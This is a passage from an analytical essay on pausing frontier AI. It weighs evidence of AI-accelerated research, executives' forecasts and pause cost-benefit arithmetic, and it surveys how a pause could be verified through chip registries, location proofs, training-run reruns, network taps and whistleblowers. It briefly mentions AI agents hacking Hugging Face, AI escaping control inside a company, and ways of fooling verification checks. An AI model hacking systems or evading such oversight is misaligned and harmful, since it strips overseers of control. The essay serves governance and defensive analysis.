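METR therefore added tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. When Kapoor and colleagues asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. These failures suggest that humans still supply an essential part of AI research, so a company that wanted to stop could still slow progress a great deal by moving those people to other work. It is uncertain how long this will remain true, since models are improving on hard-to-score tasks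 too.

### What the companies say about themselves

Google DeepMind reported in October that it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI was writing most of its production code. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The two statements may be compatible, because AI could be doing more of the work while the remaining improvements get harder to find, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The company may also have changed its mind. The October report is evidence that heavy use of AI doesn't automatically produce faster progress, but the interview remark doesn't show how large the effect of recursive self-improvement is.

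According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic meets a formal threshold in its safety policy when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The announcement is therefore useful as an early warning, but it does not report a measured doubling in the rate of progress.

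Anthropic had been less definite in August. It said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In a private version of the same report, it gave a central estimate just below two but thought the true figure could plausibly be higher (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

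METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July. Cotra thought METR's November report showed that the company had crossed it. Anthropic relied on what it expected to happen. The threshold probably isn't a sharp one, since well-informed people couldn't agree within four months on whether Anthropic had passed it, even though the company had defined it, and nothing obvious changes when a speed-up goes from 1.97 to 2.

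Some researchers distrust all such announcements. After Anthropic's warning in June, Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology wrote that the big companies were jumping on the "hype train" of recursive self-improvement. Scientific American pointed out that Anthropic had confidentially filed for its stock market debut days before the warning. The filing is a reason to give more weight to METR, which took no payment from Anthropic, than to the company's own statements. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the acceleration, which METR broadly confirmed after seeing the data.

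### Do institutions set the pace?

Kapoor and colleagues think human and organizational change, more than AI's capabilities, will determine how fast AI transforms society. They reject the idea that a capability threshold decides everything, though they take recursive self-improvement seriously and expect AI to keep getting better quickly. Two of them had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

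Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. Even if a superintelligence designed a hundred cures tomorrow, they would still have to go through trials, unless people changed how they test drugs. Kapoor and colleagues call the belief that superintelligence will overcome such obstacles "technological determinism". They attribute it to many AI chief executives and, more surprisingly, to some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing capabilities as the main way to keep people safe.

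If they are right, it makes little sense to say the decisive moment has passed. AI's effects would arrive over many years as hospitals, companies and governments changed how they work, and people could influence each of those changes. Their view also weakens the most urgent case for a pause, because no single month would be the last chance to act. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. They put more weight on making society resilient to AI's harms.

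Their argument is more convincing for AI's benefits and its effects on jobs than for attacks or loss of control. A new medicine helps nobody until doctors prescribe it, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need any organization to adopt them first, and neither would an engineered virus. For dangers like these, slow institutions mainly hinder the defenders.

Like Davidson, Leicht sees a problem even without runaway self-improvement. Companies may produce a new generation of models faster than legislators can pass a bill. If they do, extra time is useful whether or not there is a decisive moment.

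## How far company leaders' forecasts support a pause

Many of the most prominent claims that powerful AI is near come from the people building it, and advocates of a pause often quote them. They argue that executives who say this technology is coming soon and may be catastrophic should stop building it. Campaigners then don't have to prove either premise themselves, and a skeptical legislator can't easily dismiss the head of Anthropic as ignorant about AI. But these executives also raise money for the technology they describe, and several have given dates that passed without their predictions coming true.

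### What the executives forecast

- **2023:** OpenAI, which Sam Altman runs, writes that superintelligence seems far off but "could arrive this decade". In October, Colbourn (2023), in *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high*, quotes this near the start of a call for a global stop.
- **August 2023:** Dario Amodei says on a podcast that something much like AGI is two to three years away, as a commenter on the forum post *The case for AGI by 2030* recalls.
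- **Late 2024:** Elon Musk predicts AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.
- **January 2025:** Amodei says that by "2026 or 2027" AI will be better than almost all humans at almost all things. Demis Hassabis thinks AGI is probably three to five years away. Altman says OpenAI is confident it knows how to build AGI, without giving a date.
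- **October 2025:** Jakub Pachocki, appearing with Altman, says OpenAI expects AI to work at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and to do more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reports.
- **January 2026:** Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI may be only one to two years from the point where "the current generation of AI autonomously builds the next".
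- **Early 2026:** Hassabis says AGI might take another decade. Altman says it "kind of went whooshing by" already. Briefly's *Do You Feel the AGI Yet?* sets the two remarks side by side.
- **June 2026:** Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writes that powerful AI is likely if current trends last another year or two.
- **December 2026:** Altman says humanity is "on the eve of the singularity", as Newsweek's Tom Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports.

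These forecasts concern different things. Musk's was about outdoing one person, Pachocki's was about a job inside OpenAI, and Amodei's January remark was about AI that builds its own successor. Hassabis's and Altman's forecasts were a decade apart in early 2026, probably more because they defined AGI differently than because they disagreed about the technology.

Most of the forecasts are also qualified with a "could", a "may" or an "if", which others tend to drop when they repeat them. Amodei wrote in January that powerful AI might be one to two years away but "could also be considerably further out", and that the trend behind his view was not certain to continue. The next day, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* that Amodei had said AI as capable as all humans "will arrive within the next two years".

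### From an essay to a bill

In March 2026, within two months of the same essay's publication, Bernie Sanders proposed a moratorium on new data centers. The findings at the start of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) quote Amodei's warning in the essay that humanity will soon receive "almost unimaginable power". For a timeline, they cite Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who had predicted that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. They omit Amodei's remark about AI building its successor, although it bears more directly on losing control.

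They also claimed that the heads of the major AI companies had called for "reasonable pauses". This claim goes further than the evidence in the bill. As Sanders's Senate office describes it, Hassabis said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies had paused too, and Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. The moratorium would start in the United States as soon as the bill became law. The bill would put some pressure on countries without comparable laws by banning exports of AI hardware to them, but it wouldn't meet either man's condition.

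Other campaigners rely on what executives have said about the danger. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. A PauseAI flyer cites "the CEOs of every major AI company" and calls it "stunningly reckless" to ignore such a warning. In a comment published by Hardin, Stuart Russell defended the 2025 call for a prohibition and described superintelligence as a technology that, "according to its developers", has a significant chance of causing human extinction.

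Citing company leaders' forecasts to support a pause is an argument from the opponent's own commitments. A leader who has signed statements about the danger can't consistently call it a fantasy. But leaders can still reject a pause without contradicting themselves if they believe, as most do, that someone else would build the technology anyway. To refute that belief, advocates need evidence about rivals and enforcement, which quotations from executives don't provide.

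### How much is an executive's word worth?

A forecast should raise a listener's confidence in it only if the speaker is more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will be able to do most intellectual work within two years, and a chief executive then says that it will. If executives make this forecast 90% of the time when it is true but also 60% of the time when it is false, the legislator's estimate should rise only to 27%. If they instead make it just 10% of the time when it is false, the estimate should rise to 69%.

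People who see the forecasts as a sales pitch think the first case is closer to reality. Fortune (2025) observed that such predictions help justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing hardware and energy. It contrasted them with a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which over three-quarters of respondents doubted that scaling up current methods would be enough to reach AGI.

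The forecasts may instead reflect inside knowledge. Executives see models months before the public does and know how much computing power their companies have ordered. This makes them well placed to forecast the next model or two, but it helps less with forecasting AGI, which may depend on ideas nobody has had yet.

A third reading is that the statements are admissions against interest, which courts give extra weight because people rarely invent facts that damage themselves. Altman said in September that OpenAI had "needed more time" to catch up on safety, alignment and security, according to Common Dreams. In December he said he wasn't very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and that it would need limits on "how fast and how far" it goes. A chief executive who only wanted to impress investors would have little reason to say either.

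Executives' claim that AGI is near helps their companies raise money, so it deserves more skepticism than their claim that AGI is dangerous, which invites regulation and lawsuits. Anthropic is a partial exception. Kahn points out that its concern for safety has helped it win business customers, because the measures that make its models safer also make them more reliable. He calls Amodei's essay both a call to action and a "novella-length marketing message", though he doesn't doubt its sincerity.

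The Decoder reports harsher criticism from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who faulted Amodei for warning about AGI in public while building the same kind of system. LeCun also had a stake in the debate, since Meta competed with Anthropic and had its own reasons to oppose rules based on such warnings.

### Staff, evaluators and money

Coxon said that senior figures expressed more fear in private than to the press, and the employees' statement on pacing AI had more than 1,350 signatures when 80,000 Hours published *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. This is good evidence that the leaders are sincere, because if their warnings were mainly for investors, employees should be calmer in private than leaders are in public. It is weaker evidence that the leaders are right, because employees often own shares, talk mostly to one another and may all be making the same mistake.

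Outside evaluators are a better check on accuracy. METR broadly confirmed that Anthropic's progress had sped up, but it measured the company's pace in 2026, which doesn't show when Anthropic will reach AGI.

Spending is harder to interpret. Altman has called building computing capacity one of the most expensive infrastructure projects in history. According to Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), he also said that OpenAI had given up good products, including its video generator Sora and its Atlas browser, to focus on general intelligence, scientific discovery and infrastructure. That suggests he believes his forecasts, but someone who expected AI to be merely very profitable might build the same data centers.

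A company's decision to give up money because of the danger is more revealing than its leaders' forecasts. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic has delayed a training run. The same article quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who argues that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. His example is OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI replies that it is working on safeguards that no government yet requires, such as a formal policy for reporting serious incidents.

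OpenAI's lobbying is a reason to doubt how much regulation the company would accept, but it doesn't show that its leaders are lying about the danger. A company can believe that its product is dangerous and still resist rules that would cost it money. Tobacco companies resisted such rules for decades while believing their product was dangerous, although they denied the danger in public.

### How the forecasts have turned out

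In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He checked an article he had published in March 2025 and formal forecasts he had made for LEAP, a panel that also surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. He also checked a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers and *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress.

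| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
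| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open math problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He suggests as a rule of thumb that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

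"Slightly" understates a delay that can triple the wait. If the rule also held for longer forecasts, which nobody has shown, Amodei's January 2026 forecast of "one to two years" would mean any time from January 2027 to January 2032. The difference matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to pause now or spend three years preparing.

Todd's comparison is also limited because most of the questions were about benchmarks and revenue. All of them covered the same burst of rapid progress, so they are closer to one observation than to five. If progress had slowed, the superforecasters would have looked wiser than the company leaders. Todd also notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

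Forecasters did better on some other questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, forecasters expected 60% and AI scored 72.6%. Their forecasts were much too low on only one of the benchmarks, the hacking test Cybench, where AI scored 20 percentage points above the median forecast.

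Several of the executives' forecasts failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five prominent predictions by August and marked four as missed. The misses include Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five predictions are too few to establish a failure rate, and the ledger covers the most attention-grabbing ones, which may be more likely to fail.

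The ledger also lists Amodei's early 2025 prediction that AI would soon be writing 90% of code as a miss. According to Kahn, the prediction proved largely true at Anthropic, but in January 2026 AI was writing only about 20% to 40% of the code at most other businesses. Altman made a similar mistake. He admitted in August that he had expected GPT-4 to transform the software industry quickly, and that he had overestimated how quickly companies and people change their habits. He still copies and pastes between emails himself, although OpenAI sells an agent that could do it.

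Company leaders have been better at predicting what AI can do than how quickly people will use it. For example, OpenAI announced in September 2026, the month it had named a year earlier, that it had reached its goal of building an AI research intern, though the company judged this itself. This pattern somewhat helps advocates of a pause, because an AI could escape control inside a company before other businesses had adopted it.

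### Is Amodei's date moving?

The commenter who recalled Amodei's 2023 forecast found it suspicious that he was still saying "two to three years" in 2025, and compared him to Musk, who kept predicting that fully self-driving cars were nearly ready. Readers can check this comparison against the dates Amodei's statements imply.

| Date of statement | Time remaining | Implied arrival |
|---|---|---|
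| August 2023 | 2–3 years | August 2025 to August 2026 |
| January 2025 | 2–3 years | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| January 2026 | 1–2 years | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| June 2026 | 1–2 years, if trends continue | June 2027 to June 2028 |

The commenter was right about the first interval, when Amodei's expected date for powerful AI moved back as fast as time passed. Over the following year, the date did not change. In the 34 months from August 2023 to June 2026, it moved back by 22 months, so by Amodei's account powerful AI is getting closer. These figures are rough because his wording varied. In January 2025, for instance, he spoke both of "two to three years" and of 2026 or 2027.

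### The same forecast as a reason to build faster

In his June essay, Amodei argues that if powerful AI is a year or two away, governments should require outside testing and be able to block dangerous models. He concludes from the same forecast that democracies should tightly control the supply of chips and stay ahead, because a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

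Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". That last claim is true only if AI will soon be powerful enough to decide the contest between the two countries. Bessent's argument therefore relies on much the same forecast as that of the campaigners for a pause, so an official who makes it can't fairly dismiss their forecast as hype.

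A nearer date makes both losing control of AI and losing the race to build it more urgent, so it can't show which is worse. It also brings the benefits closer, so people would give up more by waiting. Advocates of a pause who quote an executive's date still have to argue separately that the danger of losing control outweighs both the risk of losing the race and the benefits given up by waiting.

### Does the case need a confident forecast?

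Some advocates think a small chance of AGI arriving early is reason enough to act. The original post in the early-2026 forum discussion *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%* argues that governments should plan around the date by which there is a 10% chance of AGI, rather than the more usual 50%. Prediction sites put that 10% date at about the end of 2026. The post adapts an analogy from Stuart Russell to argue that humanity would be doing far more to prepare if there were a 10% chance of aliens landing this year.

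One critic objected that the sites were forecasting the wrong thing. On Metaculus, a single system would count as "weak AGI" if it passed a Turing test, an SAT math exam and a test of interpreting ambiguous sentences, and learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A company could train one model on all four tasks without making it dangerous. The post's writer replied that a unified system with these abilities could probably do much else, but agreed that the ability to do AI research would be a more relevant test. The critic had a good point, because when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its leaders and Jensen Huang spoke of AGI having arrived, and no catastrophe followed.

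The argument is sound if the forecast is about dangerous AI and the other numbers are right. Let p be the chance that AI capable of causing a global catastrophe arrives within three years, x the chance that it then causes one, r the share of that risk that a pause would remove, and H the number of lives lost in a catastrophe.

A pause has two kinds of cost. D is the number of lives lost because the pause delays the medical benefits of such AI, which happens only if the AI would otherwise have arrived. F is everything else, such as enforcement and slower progress in ordinary AI, converted into an equivalent number of lives. People pay F even if dangerous AI was never close. A pause is worthwhile if

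p(xrH − D) > F

Suppose, for illustration, that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, that x is 10%, and that a pause would remove a quarter of the risk. If dangerous AI is coming, the pause would then save 200 million lives on average. Suppose the delay would also lose 40 million lives in that case, leaving a net gain of 160 million, and that the pause's other downsides are as bad as losing 10 million lives whether or not the AI is coming. With a 10% chance that it is coming, the expected gain is 16 million lives, which outweighs the 10 million. With a 20% chance, the expected gain is 32 million. The pause is worthwhile on these numbers if the chance is above about 6%.

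The other assumptions matter at least as much as the forecast:

| Change to the example | Chance of arrival needed to justify a pause |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| Other costs equal 40 million lives instead of 10 million | 25% |
| The pause removes a tenth of the risk instead of a quarter | 25% |
| The chance of catastrophe is 2% instead of 10% | No chance is high enough |

A 10% to 20% chance is therefore enough to justify a pause only if pausing has fairly small downsides and works fairly well. If careful companies stopped and careless ones took the lead, a pause could increase the risk, and it would do more harm the closer dangerous AI was.

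The example also shows how much an executive's forecast can add to the case for a pause. Someone who starts with a 5% chance of arrival and gives the forecast as little weight as a sales pitch, as in the first case above, should raise that chance to about 7%, just enough to justify a pause in the original example. But another participant in the forum discussion put the chance of AGI before the end of 2035 at less than 1 in 10,000. Even the more trustworthy executive's forecast would raise that to less than 0.1%, far too low to justify a pause on these numbers.

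## Whether enforcement can be built in time

A pause reduces risk only if somebody can enforce it. The strongest case that nobody will manage this in time starts from the shortest forecasts, such as Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year. Governments would first have to decide on a pause, which takes D years. Engineers and inspectors would then have to build a way of checking that everyone complies (verification), which takes V years. If dangerous AI is T years away, an enforceable pause can start in time only if

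D + V < T

Scher and Thiergart's 2024 survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that the vast majority of possible methods needed years of research first. If V is two and T is one, a pause comes too late even if every government agrees to it tomorrow. Engineers are still far from finishing the tools. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, written after the employees' statement of July 2026, the firm was piloting its checking system on a single rack of chips, while a frontier data center has thousands of racks.

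This argument is right about the most secure tools. But V varies between tools. Some checks need hardly any preparation, and a pause that relied on them would itself delay dangerous AI. Adding D and V is also only correct if nobody starts building until governments have decided. If work starts now, the two periods overlap, and only the longer one has to be shorter than T.

### Counting the chips

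A government that wants to break an agreement can lie about what its known data centers are doing, or it can use data centers that nobody knows about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six kinds of check that would make both harder. Three use hardware, either inside AI chips or attached to them, and the others rely on whistleblowers, interviews and spies. All six are meant for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, so they would miss small experiments.

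Inspectors would first need a list of chips, so owners would register every advanced chip and its location. Inspectors would then visit, count a random sample and install cameras to make sure that no chips left the building. Scher and Thiergart think that inspections could begin at once and that governments could set up a registry in less than a year. New chips are fairly easy to follow, because fewer than 20 factories make them. But companies have already sold millions, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of where those are. Even a perfect count at a declared site would also miss any chips that the owner hadn't declared.

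The list would have to extend well beyond the famous companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power.

Chips could also prove their location. A server at a known address sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within one millisecond can be at most 150 kilometers away. The weak point is the key, because anyone who extracts it can have another machine answer in the chip's place while the real chip is on another continent. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand an attack by a well-funded intelligence service.

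They thought that designing and testing more secure chips would take at least two years, and that it would take more than another year for the new chips to make up most of those in use. A faster option is to place a small secure processor beside an existing chip and enclose both in a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips. Installers would need physical access to every chip, so this method also depends on a good list of chips.

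### Looking for hidden data centers

Intelligence agencies can search for undeclared sites in satellite images and records of electricity use, which works best for very large sites. The world has tens of thousands of data centers. Few of them contain AI chips, and those few look much like the rest from outside. Scher and Thiergart think the search might succeed if the agreement only had to prevent sites with more than about 50,000 AI chips.

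That is too many to be reassuring, because 50,000 H100s, at 10^15 useful operations a second each, reach 10^26 operations in a little over three weeks. A site with 5,000 takes about 230 days but draws only about seven megawatts, which is unremarkable for an ordinary data center. Developers are also getting better at splitting one training run across distant sites, so a country could spread the work over even smaller buildings.

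For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for buildings. Satellites are more useful for confirming that a known site has shut down.

### Checking what the chips are doing

In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit worked out how inspectors might check a training run afterward. The design in Shavit (2023), *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, has three parts:

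1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model that the chip is training.
2. The developer keeps a record of the run detailed enough to show how it led to those snapshots.
3. Governments monitor the chip supply so that nobody can collect a large number of untracked chips.

Inspectors could then start from one snapshot, repeat the recorded stretch of training that follows it and check whether they arrive at the next snapshot. They wouldn't have to repeat all the training. If they rerun a random 1% of the stretches, and a rerun always exposes a false record, they have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of catching at least one false record from a developer who has falsified 300 stretches.

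A rerun might not always expose a false record. Baker and colleagues list code and data designed to fool partial reruns as an unsolved problem. Neither the United States nor China would want the other to see its models, so the rerun would also have to take place on computers both governments trust, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order.

Other devices would monitor the chips as they work. A network tap copies the data passing between chips, and a sensor measures physical properties such as power use. Inspectors then compare the readings with what the owner says the chips were doing. Engineers could fit both devices to existing data centers, which makes them the most promising hardware for a pause in the next few years. But Baker and colleagues expect that a determined government could evade every hardware check until researchers make substantial progress.

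Amodo's pilot combines network taps with partial reruns. Amodo also reports that the start-up Lucid Computing runs a testbed in which a government-funded team tries to defeat such devices and publishes the results, including the failures. Public testing of this kind is valuable because the firms that know the tools best also hope to sell them.

Inspectors can avoid much of this difficulty if they only need to rule out training. Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, whereas answering a user's question produces only a little text. Inspectors could divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips and restrict the connections out of each group, so that it could serve customers but not join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code, though inspectors would have to visit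 and keep watch.

Inference-only verification checks that chips are running only approved models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, agrees that it could support a global pause on training, and that checking whether a training run stays under a limit is probably harder. But Lui warns against putting all effort into the easier method, because only the harder one would let some training continue.

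Inference-only checks would also miss an AI doing research on its successor, because the chips would be running a model, which such checks allow. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) concentrates on unauthorized development and leaves the detection of unauthorized uses, such as AI research that could get out of control, to later work. Inspectors could partly address this by limiting who may use the chips, but they would then need to know something about the users and their work.

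### Auditors inside the companies

The task is easier within one country, since a government can demand records, enter buildings and prosecute people who lie. A regulator could start with companies' reports of how they use their chips. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit short of switching chips off depends on audited reports of this kind. A company with unmonitored chips could easily break even a required waiting period before using a new model for research.

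Larsen and Dean propose that each company log every job on its chips, recording the number of chip-hours, the type of work, the user and the model. They concede that this basic log is not robust enough for a real slowdown, when companies would have a strong motive to cheat. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company with a cap of 15% could secretly use 21% to make models more capable. That would be a serious breach, but still only about a third of the 64% that a company without a cap uses in their example.

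Evaluators who work inside a company, as Anthropic has promised to allow, could compare the log with what they see. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, already includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing power. But METR's study that autumn did not include the planned check of this allocation, so the figures still come only from the company.

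### People who know

Training a frontier model secretly requires many people to keep quiet. A government can interview engineers and set up a program to protect and reward whistleblowers without any new technology. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs ready to use, but they are less sure how well the programs work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

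Suppose that each person in a secret project independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one person reports it is then 87% with 200 people, but only 18% with 20. In practice, people's decisions are not independent, since one arrest may frighten the rest into silence, and a government can choose its most loyal engineers.

AI is taking over more of the work of building AI, so a secret project will need fewer people. By the same calculation, whistleblowers may then become less useful just as the models become more dangerous. Interviews may become less useful for the same reason. This is a particular problem if timelines are short, because whistleblowers are the check that governments could have soonest.

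### How long it took to set up weapons inspections

Amodo points to nuclear arms control as a precedent. The record includes both very slow and very fast cases.

| Inspections | Starting point | Beginning of work | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency | President Eisenhower proposes it, December 1953 | Agency comes into being, July 1957 | 3 years 7 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Countries start signing, January 1993 | First inspections, June 1997 | 4 years 5 months |
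| US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles | Both countries sign, December 1987 | First inspections, July 1988 | 7 months |
| Iraq after the Gulf War | UN Security Council orders disarmament, April 1991 | First inspections, May 1991 | 6 weeks |
| Syria's chemical weapons | The United States and Russia agree on a plan, September 2013 | Inspectors arrive, October 2013 | Under 3 weeks |

These figures don't include the time diplomats spent negotiating the treaties, which made the whole process much longer. Talks on the missile treaty began in 1981 and broke down for more than a year. Talks on chemical weapons lasted over a decade.

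The fast cases had advantages an AI pause would lack. Iraq had just lost a war. Syria was a weak country under threat of attack, and an organization with trained chemical weapons inspectors already existed. The missile treaty is a better comparison, because two rival superpowers let each other's inspectors in within months of signing. But those inspectors were checking large objects at known bases and didn't have to work out what a computer was calculating.

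Moving quickly left gaps in enforcement in both Iraq and Syria. The Iraqi government hid a biological weapons program from UN inspectors for four years, and the Syrian government kept some of its chemical program secret. Checking only declared sites is also risky. Through the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited the nuclear material that Iraq had declared but missed a secret weapons program, part of it at the same complex. Governments did not agree to give inspectors broader powers until 1997, six years after the program was discovered.

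A crisis can shorten the time governments need to decide. Baker and colleagues cite the responses to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to the Cuban Missile Crisis as evidence that a grave enough threat can produce quick cooperation, even between rivals. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a ban on most nuclear tests in August 1963, less than ten months after the missile crisis. They reached agreement partly by limiting the ban to explosions in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance. They had failed to agree on inspections for underground tests, so they let those continue.

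Poor verification can also delay a treaty for years. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the size of underground nuclear tests, but the treaty didn't enter into force until 1990, largely because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988, scientists from each country measured a test at the other's site, which helped end the dispute. Amodo recommends this joint experiment as a model for AI. American and Chinese engineers could run a similar one on a few racks of chips even if neither government had agreed to a pause.

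### A two-year timeline and a five-year timeline

By these standards, agreeing on a pause in a year would be fast, but governments could do it if something frightened them. In the table, agreement is assumed to take a year, and getting inspectors into declared sites another six months. The other lead times come from Scher and Thiergart.

| Measure | Time to build | Ready if work starts after the decision | Ready if work starts now |
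|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors at declared sites | 6 months | 1.5 years from now | About 1 year, if inspectors train beforehand |
| Chip registry | Under 1 year | Under 2 years | About 1 year |
| Secure devices beside existing chips | 2 to 3 years | 3 to 4 years | 2 to 3 years |
| Secure location built into most chips in use | Over 3 years | Over 4 years | Over 3 years |

If dangerous AI is five years away, inspectors, the registry and the devices will all be ready in time, even if nobody starts work until governments have decided. Secure chips might be ready too. If it is two years away, only inspectors and the registry will be ready, and the registry barely. Starting now would give both more time to spare, but the devices would still be ready at the last moment at best. If it is a year away, as in Cotra's extrapolation, nothing will be ready in time unless governments decide much faster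 than this.

The estimates are two years old, and some of the work is now done. AI may help with the rest, since a tool that speeds up AI research should speed up some of this engineering too. But it can't do much to shorten the time a factory needs to produce hundreds of thousands of devices, or the time two governments that distrust each other need to satisfy themselves that neither has built in a secret weakness.

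The early measures don't have to last forever. They have to slow progress enough for the better ones to arrive before dangerous AI does. Suppose that a crude pause begins after 1.5 years and that progress then continues at a fraction f of its usual speed, because of hidden chips, imperfect inspections and research that needs few chips. Dangerous AI then arrives after

1.5 + (T − 1.5)/f

years. With a two-year timeline, half a year of full-speed progress is left when the pause begins. If engineers start on the secure devices only after the decision and need three years, the devices are ready in year four, so the crude pause has to cut progress to less than a fifth of its usual speed. If they start now, the devices are ready in year three, and cutting progress to a third is enough.

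Early research therefore helps even if governments never decide any faster. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that near-term research and government policy can lower the cost of later agreements and ease security worries about them. Some of the work might also pay for itself. The forum post *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* suggests commercial uses, such as proving to customers that a company ran the model they paid for.

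National rules could come sooner than a treaty. The AI Futures Project's plan for an international slowdown, *AI 2040: Plan A*, put international coordination before serious domestic regulation. Lifland and colleagues now think it may be better to start with domestic regulation and expand from there. Auditors would then have practiced on American companies before inspecting Chinese ones. But domestic rules alone don't satisfy the condition if a foreign company is close behind.

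### Switching the chips off

In the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools for verifying AI workloads aren't ready yet. If governments agreed to stop training now, they would probably have to close data centers and check on them with inspectors and satellites. Better tools would later allow the data centers to reopen.

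A shutdown is much easier to check than a limit. An idle data center draws little power and gives off little heat, and an inspector can confirm that the chips are off without knowing what they would compute or seeing any models or code. A government could begin with the largest sites and have owners move chips from smaller ones into a few guarded buildings. Scher and Thiergart recommend this consolidation anyway because it leaves fewer places to watch.

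Cotra's square-root formula for research gives a rough idea of the effect. If inspectors switched off 95% of the computing power for experiments and the amount of labor stayed the same, methods would improve at √0.05, or about 22%, of their usual speed. If 10% of the computing power stayed on, the figure would be about 32%. Even the slower rate is fast enough to defeat a crude pause that has to last until year four, but both rates are just slow enough for one that has to last until year three.

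The real slowdown might be greater, because much of the labor now comes from AI, which also needs chips. But the formula was not designed for such an extreme case. Researchers with few chips might concentrate on the best experiments and lose less than the formula predicts.

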